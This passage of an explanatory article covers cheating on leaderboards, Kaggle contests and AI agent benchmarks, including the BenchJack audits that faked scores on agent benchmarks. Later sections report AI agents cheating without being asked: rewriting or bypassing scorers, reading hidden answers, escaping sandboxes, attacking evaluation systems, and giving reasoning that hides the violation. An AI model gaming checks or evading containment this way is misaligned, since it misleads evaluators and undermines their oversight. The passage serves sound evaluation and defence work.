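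LMArena argues, more convincingly, that this advantage fades. Visitors keep asking new questions and casting new votes after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back toward its true value. A fixed set of hidden labels doesn't correct lucky scores this way. However, new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this selection good because it helps developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting to one audience.

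Singh and colleagues found some evidence for their view by training a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as its judge, so the result is not evidence about human voters. The objection has some force, although the researchers report that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's. Access to the data was also uneven. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third combined.

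The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena said that developers could already test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules in March 2024. Software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply on social media didn't address the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well each company is doing.

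Arena has since changed some of its rules but still allows private testing. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, developers may test several versions before a release and receive the results privately. If they release one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This deals with lucky scores, but visitors still can't see how many versions a company tried or how the others scored.

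## The PetFinder contest: hidden answers inside a winning program

The winners of Kaggle's 2019 PetFinder contest collected real answers from outside the contest and hid them in the program they submitted. They didn't have to work out the answers from their scores, as contestants who probe a leaderboard do. Kaggle ran the program and ranked it first, and nobody exposed the trick for nine months.

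PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran the contest with Kaggle from December 28, 2018, to March 28, 2019, and offered 100,000 ringgit in prizes. Contestants had to predict from a pet's online profile how quickly somebody would adopt it. The site wanted to turn the best programs into tools that would show shelters how to make their profiles more appealing. About 2,000 teams entered. A team of three called BestPetting came first and won $10,000. On April 10, PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated its "well-deserved winners".

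### How the answers stayed hidden

PetFinder.my's listings are public, so an outsider could find out what had happened to pets in the hidden test set. DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy* explains that BestPetting copied this information from the website and stored it in what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. The program decoded the answers as it ran. The decoding passed through many layers of functions with ordinary names, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, so a casual reader would have taken it for routine data handling.

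The team used the real answers for only about one pet in ten. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, said this kept the final score "realistic". A perfect score would have raised suspicion immediately, because no one can predict exactly how long a pet will wait from its profile. The other predictions came from a real, fairly good model. Without the stolen answers, it would have finished around 100th, in the top 5% or so.

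That estimate comes from Benjamin Minixhofer, the Austrian contestant who uncovered the cheating. He had placed sixth while still in high school, and PetFinder.my's *AI Taskforce* introduces him as a self-taught 19-year-old who volunteered to write software for the site. Several people had offered to help the site use the winning programs, but Minixhofer told Vice that, as far as he knew, only he stuck with it. He found the hidden answers while working out how BestPetting's program handled its data, which he had to understand to adapt it.

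Kaggle had run the same code and accepted the result. Running it again would not have exposed the cheating, because the submission contained the answers and would have produced the same score every time. Someone had to read the code closely enough to ask why a model for predicting adoptions needed to decode an identifier.

In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a member with the platform's highest rank, Grandmaster. The evidence pointed to him as "the key party", according to the announcement Vice quotes. Pleskov apologized for the team, said he intended to return the prize money, and wrote that he had done it for Kaggle ranking points, not money. He also lost his job at H2O.ai, a software company that advertised the Grandmasters it employed, although he had entered the contest before joining. The company updated Bhutani (2019), *Takeaways from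 the World's largest Kaggle Grandmaster Panel*, to note that one panelist had lost the title and was no longer with H2O.ai as of January 10.

Kaggle declined to comment and referred Vice to a post by Walter Reade, a Kaggle data scientist, that restated the company's stance on cheating. Vice's article mentions no new safeguards. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make every winning solution public. The rules already required an open-source license, but a team could choose one without publishing anything, and he said even contest hosts misunderstood this.

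Publishing the code would let rivals read it, and they have good reason to read it closely. But in May 2026 a contestant on Zindi, another contest platform, warned that organizers might be fooled even when they have the winning code. A cheater who knows the hidden answers can adjust an honest-looking combination of models until its predictions fit them, so the program contains no stored answers for a reader to find.

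### Why unseen data did not help

The PetFinder contest already used one of the better defenses available. In Kaggle's early contests, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, people prepared their predictions on their own computers, where they could see the unlabeled test examples. In one contest described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), somebody labeled the entire public test set by hand within days of launch.

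Contestants can also gain from test examples without labeling them. For example, they might calculate averages over the training and test data together and use those to prepare a model's inputs. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) found that contestants in two Kaggle contests often did this kind of thing.

The 2013 organizers recommend releasing the test data only after everyone has submitted a finished model. Contestants then run their models on it, and the organizers check that the winning predictions came from the model submitted earlier. Code competitions go further by having contestants upload a program, which Kaggle runs on data it never releases.

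Replacing the visible test data with hidden data works well against simple tricks. In a recent contest on predicting underground geology, one contestant let AI agents write nearly all the code, according to the contestant's account on bubbles.town. One agent repeatedly tried to hard-code the answers for the three visible test wells, which was useless because Kaggle replaces those wells with hidden ones.

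Kaggle could keep the PetFinder test file secret, but not what had happened to the pets. Checking that the submitted program produced the predictions didn't help either, because the answers were hidden inside the program. Kaggle's staff now recommend the much stricter assumption that test data has leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*). By that standard, the PetFinder answers had leaked before the contest began.

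An organizer could score the programs on pets listed after the deadline, since nobody can look up adoptions that haven't happened yet. Winners would wait months for their prize and the host would have to keep collecting data, but preventing cheating would no longer depend on keeping the answers secret.

A Kaggle contest had the same weakness eight years earlier. The 2011 contest asked contestants to predict which users of an unnamed social network were connected, and the organizers had replaced the users' names with random numbers. The network was the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011, *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*) collected their own copy of Flickr's public connections and matched it to the contest data by the pattern of links. They identified both users in about 65% of the 8,960 test pairs, with about 95% accuracy, and used ordinary prediction for the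 rest. They beat 118 other teams. Once they had a clear lead, they told the organizers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organizers found the method acceptable and let them win.

### The patient numbers in the KDD Cup

Often the organizer gives the answers away by accident, so nobody has to collect them. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (what the model has to predict) that should not legitimately be available. For example, a model that predicts illness from the number of sick days taken will look impressive but be useless.

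The 2008 KDD Cup had a famous leak. Siemens supplied data from mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and asked contestants to build models to detect it. Each patient had an identification number that should have been unrelated to whether they had cancer. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) plotted the numbers and found that they fell into groups with very different cancer rates.

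| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. The organizers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases, and the numbers still showed which group a patient came from.

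Perlich and colleagues gave their model the group as an extra input and won both of the contest's tasks. In the first, contestants ranked suspicious spots in the images. Adding the group raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's own tests, a gain about as large as the team's final lead over the runner-up. In the second, contestants submitted the longest list of healthy patients they could, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the patient numbers, and at around 1,100 with them.

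Deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak. The team tested whether a model could guess a patient's group from the image measurements alone, using only spots that were not cancerous. It did fairly well for two of the groups, perhaps because the images came from different equipment. Every contestant's model therefore probably benefited somewhat from the leak, even if its builders never looked at a patient number.

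Sculley and colleagues list many more leaks from Kaggle's history. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organizers processed the files one class at a time and forgot to reset the timestamps, so contestants could read the answers from the file dates. In another contest, a research paper had already described the earthquake data used for the test.

### Preventing and repairing accidental leaks

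*Leakage in data mining* recommends managing the data carefully from the start, then keeping what a model may learn from separate from what it has to predict. For predictions about the future, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, base this separation on time. The organizer fixes the moment when someone would have to make the decision, and the model may use only what was known by then.

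This is harder than it sounds, because people update databases without keeping the old versions. Some of the same researchers once tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products, including one called Websphere, and added text from the companies' websites. The word "Websphere" was an excellent predictor, but the researchers only had the current websites, and companies probably mentioned the product because they had already bought it.

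Cleaning the data afterwards can create new leaks. In a 2008 contest on predicting pneumonia, the organizers deleted only the pneumonia code from each hospital record, so a record with no diagnosis almost certainly belonged to a pneumonia patient. Perlich, who worked on both contests, advised organizers in a guest lecture to start again from the raw data and keep a timestamp on every entry, according to mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012).

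Some leaks will get through, so organizers also need a plan for repairing a contest that has already started. Zindi announces any leak it learns of and reserves the right to replace the data, close the contest or relaunch it. In June 2026, contestants in one of Zindi's contests (2026) found that the order of the test rows gave away information. They reported it on the public forum and asked the organizers to shuffle the rows and rescore the existing submissions.

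### Skill or cheating?

Perlich and colleagues agreed that the pattern in the patient numbers was no use to a doctor, but they did not apologize for using it. They considered finding it an important part of good data analysis. A careful analyst looks at the data without deciding in advance what matters, and so would catch a leak in a real medical project before anyone relied on the model. Perlich's team had also used only what the organizers gave them.

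A ban on exploiting leaks would be hard to enforce fairly, because people can exploit a leak without knowing it. In the pneumonia contest, the team gave its model a clue about the deleted codes and scored an AUC of 0.88. The team then got the same score without the clue, apparently because its software had already picked up the pattern. Rosset and colleagues estimate that the leak alone would give an AUC of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's 0.83.

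The objection is that the host pays for a model and gets a way to exploit a flaw in the contest. Perlich herself said that winning through a leak is easier than building a good model. The contestants who asked Zindi to shuffle the rows complained that the leak was hiding differences in quality on the leaderboard, which is unfair to everyone who worked on the intended problem.

Rosset and colleagues add that a suspicious input is sometimes legitimate. If the patient numbers had reflected regions where cancer is more common, a doctor could reasonably have used that information. They rejected this explanation for the KDD Cup, where a patient's group seems to have depended on whether she had cancer.

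Both sides have a point, because whether a contestant with a misleading score cheated depends on the rules and on what she told the organizers. Perlich and colleagues published their method after winning, and Narayanan and colleagues disclosed theirs during the contest. BestPetting went to great lengths to hide what it had done, which is hard to see as anything but fraud. Reporting a leak early is best for everyone else, but the finder gives up an advantage. Organizers could compensate finders by paying for such reports, as OpenCTF did for flaws in its scoreboard.

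Developers of AI agents now face the same choice when they write an agent's instructions. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) presents an agent for research benchmarks, including one built from old Kaggle contests. Before training any model, the agent has to check whether the test data overlap with the training data and, if more than half the rows match, copy the known labels. The developers had not measured how often the check finds a leak. Copied labels don't show how well an agent builds models, though a human contestant might call this thorough analysis.

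## Audits that broke AI agent benchmarks without solving the tasks

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tested how high an AI agent could score on a benchmark without solving the tasks. The best-known attempt came from the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, when Hao Wang, a PhD student, and four colleagues used an automated exploiter to attack eight influential benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploiter solved no tasks but scored 100% on six benchmarks (one of these figures is rounded), about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer.

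According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the benchmarks with perfect scores included SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a command line. Both harnesses were built on the assumption that test results were genuine, even though the tests ran where the agent's work could interfere with them. Many university autograders have the same layout.

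Other benchmarks the team examined had scorers that barely checked the work. FieldWorkArena accepted any final message from the agent, regardless of its content. CAR-bench inserted the agent's words into the instructions for an AI judge, so an agent could add its own verdict. OSWorld's scorer inspects files and settings on a machine the agent controls, so an agent can sometimes put the expected result there without doing the task.

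### Eight types of flaw

In May the team followed up with *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, which presents BenchJack, an automated auditor. BenchJack examined ten benchmarks, found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits faked success on nearly all the tasks in nine of the benchmarks, including all 369 in OSWorld, and on about a third of the tasks in the tenth, AgentBench.

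The paper sorts the flaws into eight types, which mostly fit the exploit classes from human contests.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Exploit class |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent and the scorer use the same machine or process | Makes scorer tampering possible |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Answer leak |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program | Scorer tampering |
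| Unprotected AI judge | The judge may take the agent's answer for instructions | Weak check |
| Loose text matching | The scorer accepts any text that contains the answer | Weak check |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some cases earn credit without a proper check | Weak check |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results the agent could have written | Scorer tampering |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights or network access it doesn't need | Isolation failure |

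The list has no separate type for score probing, but BenchJack found a case in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from old Kaggle contests. A checking service in the agent's environment answered unlimited queries, so an agent could have used it to raise its score gradually until it earned a gold medal. Forbidden help is not on the list, probably because each audit covers one agent working alone.

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Shared environments were among the less common flaws, but they did the most damage because a single exploit usually worked on every task. In AgentBench, the flaw that let an agent change its score would also have let it take over the host machine.

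### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in the experiments) through three main stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks, and maps every point where something the tested agent controls reaches the scorer. It then checks for each type of flaw, with help from ordinary programs that search code for dangerous patterns, and records which tasks each flaw affects and how severely. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to fake success on as many tasks as possible.

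Anyone who controls a harness can make it print any score, so the exploit has to follow rules. It must run the benchmark through its official entry point, leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run, and use only information and actions that a model would have during the test. A further step checks that the exploit complies. But BenchJack plans its attack after reading the scorer's code, which a tested agent often can't see.

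The team also turned its findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns only empty responses. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a flaw. This check would have exposed the scorer that gave full marks for a missing summary.

### Why some repairs failed

The researchers had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones.

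| Benchmark | Assumption that failed in the first audit | Tasks BenchJack could still fake after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | The agent can't write to the file the scorer reads | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Nobody can rebuild the hidden labels from public data | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | The agent hasn't altered the tools that run the tests | 95% |
| SkillsBench | The agent hasn't altered the tools that run the tests | 90% |
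| SWE-bench Verified | Submitted code can't change the reported test results | 80% |
| NetArena | The agent's code can't alter the scorer that runs it | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Submitted code can't change the reported test results | 23% |
| AgentBench | The agent's answer contains only data, not a program | 15% |
| OSWorld | Output from the agent's machine is safe and truthful | 8% |
| WebArena | The agent can't reach the answers or pass by listing many | 6% |

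The best predictor of whether a repair worked was whether the data the scorer reads came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. Mareš had reached a similar conclusion about olympiad checkers that ran inside the contestant's program. Without that separation, repairs only made cheating take more work. Terminal-Bench's repair marked genuine test output with a secret value, but the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that produced the output, so false results carried the mark too. SWE-bench Verified's repair rejected submissions that touched certain files, but submissions could still change other files that ran when the tests started.

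The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the test rows kept identifiers that also appear in Kaggle's public data, where anyone can look up the labels. BenchJack still won gold in 74 of 75 contests. The exception was a contest on identifying cacti in aerial photos, where a perfect score equaled the gold cutoff and the repaired benchmark required a score above it. The paper counts this as a success for the repair, but an honest agent with perfect predictions would also miss gold.

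SWE-bench Pro did much better than the related benchmark because the repair closed the network, made the working directory read-only and had the host read the test results. The team attacked and repaired SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena in further rounds. After three rounds, BenchJack could fake fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in OSWorld and WebArena.

An audit that finds no exploits doesn't prove that none exist. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a separate audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, in which three leading models tried to cheat without seeing the scorers' code. They succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The models often found several exploits for the same task, so blocking one could leave others open.

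### The checklist and CVE-Bench

Before the Berkeley audits, another group wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that the scorer reports success only when the agent has done the task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that the group found severe problems in 8 of 10 popular benchmarks. In WebArena, for example, an agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the scorer marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Another benchmark, τ-bench, let agents pass by doing nothing, according to *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

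A benchmark can score well on the checklist and still be insecure. The Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published scores for all ten benchmarks. MLE-bench came first with 94.1 out of 100, including full marks for outcome validity, but BenchJack later faked success on almost all of its tasks. The checklist was a better warning for GAIA, which scored only 60 for task validity.

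Zhu, Kellermann and Kang applied the checklist to their own benchmark, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, and reported the results in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. One item recommends trial runs to look for shortcuts. In these runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the scorer checked only whether the server had been contacted, and the agent had contacted it directly. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

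Another item is that checks of the final state should be strict enough. Nine tasks required agents to extract information from a database using an attack that makes the database pause. The scorer only searched the database's log for a pause command, which an agent could place where it would never run. Agents now have to retrieve data from a particular column, and their success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of that drop may come from agents that carried out a real attack but stopped before retrieving anything, rather than from agents that cheated.

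Both flaws were weak checks. The revision also fixed a scorer that had counted failed logins as successes. It replaced secrets written into the benchmark's code with ones generated for each run, because the old ones might be in a future model's training data.

### BrokenBench and tests of hacking skill

CVE-Bench shows how hard it is to test an ability that also helps an agent cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues explore this with a fictional benchmark called BrokenBench. It gives an agent programs with known security flaws, each inside a container. The agent must find the flaw and prove it is exploitable. The answers stay on the host.

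BrokenBench could also give an agent a false score without a container escape or any attempt to cheat. The agent might write a testing tool that crashes because of its own bug, then attribute the crash to the program it is testing. The scorer would give it credit because it checks only for a crash. The benchmark also becomes less reliable with age. Two years after its release, most of the flaws have public write-ups, and a newer model may have learned about them in training.

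Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, meaning training that inclines an agent to follow the rules, from outer protections such as isolation and separate accounts. They think security benchmarks rely far too much on inner protections, because these tests require the agent to think like an attacker. Since outer protections can fail too, they suggest hiding random values, called canaries, in places an agent has no need to look if it follows the rules. If a canary turns up in the agent's work, the evaluator should distrust the score. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would miss an agent that reads the answers without repeating the canary.

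They also propose giving an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 and telling it to cheat. If it can't compromise the benchmark, the organizer would treat the benchmark as effectively secure. This rule gives organizers a definite standard, but the same money buys a better attacker every few months, so they would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models. The article also recommends updating the tasks regularly, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

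### Do the audits show that published scores are false?

An audit shows that someone could fake a score, not that anyone did. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the Berkeley team's paper, acknowledges that it does not test whether leading models use BenchJack's exploits in ordinary runs, and that models might find some of them hard to create. Agents do sometimes cheat without being told to, but evidence of that has to come from records of what they did.

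Audits can also overcount successful attacks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked AI models to write wrong repairs for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared every repair that passed with the official one. When the attacking model couldn't see the official repair, 31% of its passing repairs matched it, so counting every pass as a successful attack would have meant faulting the tests for accepting correct work.

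The result also depends heavily on the attacking model. Rajan found that repairs that behaved differently from the official one passed the tests on 22% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, and on an average of 58% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests were the same, so a figure like this means little unless the auditor names the attacking model. Some of these repairs may be valid alternatives. With Sonnet 5.5, only 22% of the tasks had a passing repair that differed from the official one on an input mentioned in the bug report.

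Real leaderboards give more direct evidence. Rajan examined 1,344 passing repairs by five leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed that 12 were wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, 4 of 142 passing runs were wrong, although Rajan had mostly picked tasks with sparse tests. AI models made the final judgments, and Rajan treats both counts as minimums. TestJack, a study Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it tested different models and used a different standard of proof, so the true rate is quite uncertain. Both studies count incorrect work of any kind, and most of it may be honest mistakes that the tests missed.

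OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. The Berkeley paper describes these as tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but according to Rajan, OpenAI found that the tests rejected correct solutions. Such tests make scores too low, so the figure is not evidence that scores are inflated.

Some published scores were false, but the known cases on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard include much simpler methods than BenchJack's. The maintainers removed one company's agent because its program contained encrypted solutions, and another's because its setup uploaded the tests. The first company apologized. The second called the upload an accident, and the maintainers invited the company to resubmit. In both cases the agent's developers had supplied the material, so the model didn't have to discover a flaw.

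### What the maintainers changed

OpenAI had given up on SWE-bench Verified before the April audit. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. BenchJack broke SWE-bench Pro three months later.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers first changed the leaderboard rules so that developers must submit a full record of every passing run. An AI judge reviews these records, and a run that used a loophole scores zero, though the developer can challenge the decision. Reviewing the records can show whether a particular score was faked, which no audit of the benchmark's code can do.

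On May 6 the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) credits many of the repairs to user reports, especially from the Chinese AI company Z.AI, and doesn't mention the Berkeley audit. Most of the repairs corrected the opposite error, in which good work failed. Some instructions contradicted the tests, some tasks depended on websites or software that had changed, and others allowed too little time or memory.

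In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 19 agents on both versions. Some gained more than 10 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed much the same. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them. These errors can distort a comparison as much as cheating can, and an organizer who looks only for cheating would miss them.

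The maintainers now treat the benchmark like software that needs regular updates. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown how each change affects old results. Developers must run their agents again if the maintainers change the agent's task or environment, but the maintainers can regrade stored runs if they only close a loophole in a scorer. When Rajan had a model attack version 4.1, it cheated on only 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the scorers' code. The model had one attempt per task in each setting, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

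SWE-bench Pro needed far more work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a scripted agent could get full marks under the old harness without editing any source code. In the new version, released in October, the agent can contact only the AI model that drives it. When the agent finishes, the harness copies its changes into a fresh container and runs the tests there, leaving any tools it altered in the old one. The team also reviewed the tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on them, and the project repaired 391 of the 731 and discarded 89. The team accepted an engineer's correction to a task's instructions only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone.

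The fresh container deals with scorer tampering, but it doesn't make weak tests stricter. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests were inadequate, and generally didn't write new tests. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and got wrong repairs past the tests in 23. One wrong repair was supposed to rewrite search queries by a general rule, but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Kratzke's first-year students used the same trick on the letter-counting exercise. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan wrote an additional test that the official repair passes and the wrong one fails.

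## How often AI agents cheat when nobody asks them to

Evaluators have been finding unprompted cheating in the records of ordinary tests since at least 2024.

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes an early case involving a version of o1-preview without the final safety training. In a CTF challenge, the model had to break into a server, but the server had failed to start because of a bug in the harness. While looking for it on the network, the model discovered that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software managing the containers on the host machine. It briefly tried to repair the server, then used that access to start a modified copy of the challenge and read the flag.

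OpenAI had not relied on the containers for security, and its systems stayed secure. OpenAI called the behavior benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because the model, unable to reach its goal, had gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. When OpenAI tested the finished o1 model later that year, it did not see this kind of reward hacking on the same type of task.

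### Altered scorers in METR's tests

By mid-2025 such cases were no longer isolated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed their scorers or read the answers the scorers used, much as programming contestants had done decades earlier. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 submitted a program that found the scorer's precomputed correct answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

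How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 could bypass the scoring on RE-Bench more easily because it could see the whole scoring function, which may also have given it the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software around the model, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the extra cheating.

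These figures are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs, using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for unusually high scores missed two cases that an AI monitor caught, the monitor missed one that the search caught, and only two cases turned up both ways.

METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which a few did.

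### CAISI's search through old test records

CAISI looked for cheating in tests it had already run for other purposes. There were too many records for people to read, so it gave the records to several AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer received the record of a run, the intended solution and a list of known tricks for that benchmark. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

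Hamin and Edelman give the following shares of runs that succeeded by cheating, all of them lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges from past CTFs | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
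| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The first two rows are answer leaks. GPT-5 found solutions to Cybench challenges online three times and o3 did so once. CAISI caught no other model succeeding this way. The projects that SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from have since fixed them, so later versions of their code contain the answers. On two tasks, o3 read a later version.

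Other users of SWE-bench Verified had reported a related leak, in which agents found information about later changes to a project in its stored history. CAISI also checked for this and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes, including one to tests related to the bug it was fixing. CAISI found no run in which the model viewed the fix itself.

The other two rows involve weak checks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that clearly would not have worked as a real repair. In one, it switched off the failing check. The high rate on CVE-Bench is partly due to the benchmark itself, which had only 15 tasks. Several models, including the fairly old GPT-4o, found the loopholes in some of them.

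Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents sometimes edited the tests. This did not raise their scores, because the harness restores the original tests before scoring.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In security evaluations, agents may install software and visit a few approved sites. Agents mostly went online to install software and sometimes to read documentation, so a complete ban would have blocked legitimate uses. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only by reading their published records. It therefore recommends that benchmark designers specify what agents may access.

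Some of CAISI's old rules had been too strict. Its CVE-Bench instructions forbade agents from looking up any more information about a flaw, although a human researcher would often download the software's source code to inspect it. The new instructions allow agents to download the source code but still forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Clearer rules also gave the AI reviewers fewer reasons to raise false alarms.

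Evaluators also need to enforce their rules, or the models that break them will score higher. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare. When violations are common, evaluators can add an AI judge to the scorer to mark those runs as failures. They can also publish their records so that outsiders can check them. SWE-bench had published its records, so users could later measure how much the history leak had affected its leaderboard.

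### Five models in AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI reported on cheating in its security evaluations, in which models look for flags in simulated networks. The tests permit hacking, but only within a stated scope. All five models tried to cheat, though AISI did not prompt them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

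| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. With that many runs, a gap of less than about four percentage points between two models' cheating rates could easily be chance, so the ranking of models from the same company means little. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

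AISI's rates are higher than CAISI's partly because AISI counted failed attempts too. People at AISI also read the records behind its published capability scores and know of no successful cheating that inflated those scores, though their review could have missed some.

AISI counted cheating attempts with an AI monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions and labeled both individual steps and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts, though any remaining false alarms would inflate the rates.

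The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the target. The Anthropic models more often got around restrictions in the sandbox. Some runs combined several methods, and models also probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the answer.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. A year earlier, METR had found reasoning about reward hacking in every flagged sample of o3's reasoning that it reviewed.

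AISI's most serious case resembled OpenAI's 2024 case. An accidental misconfiguration had made a task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems, and has since strengthened its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, detected on July 28, in which agents took action against real people and organizations.

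### One model, three estimates

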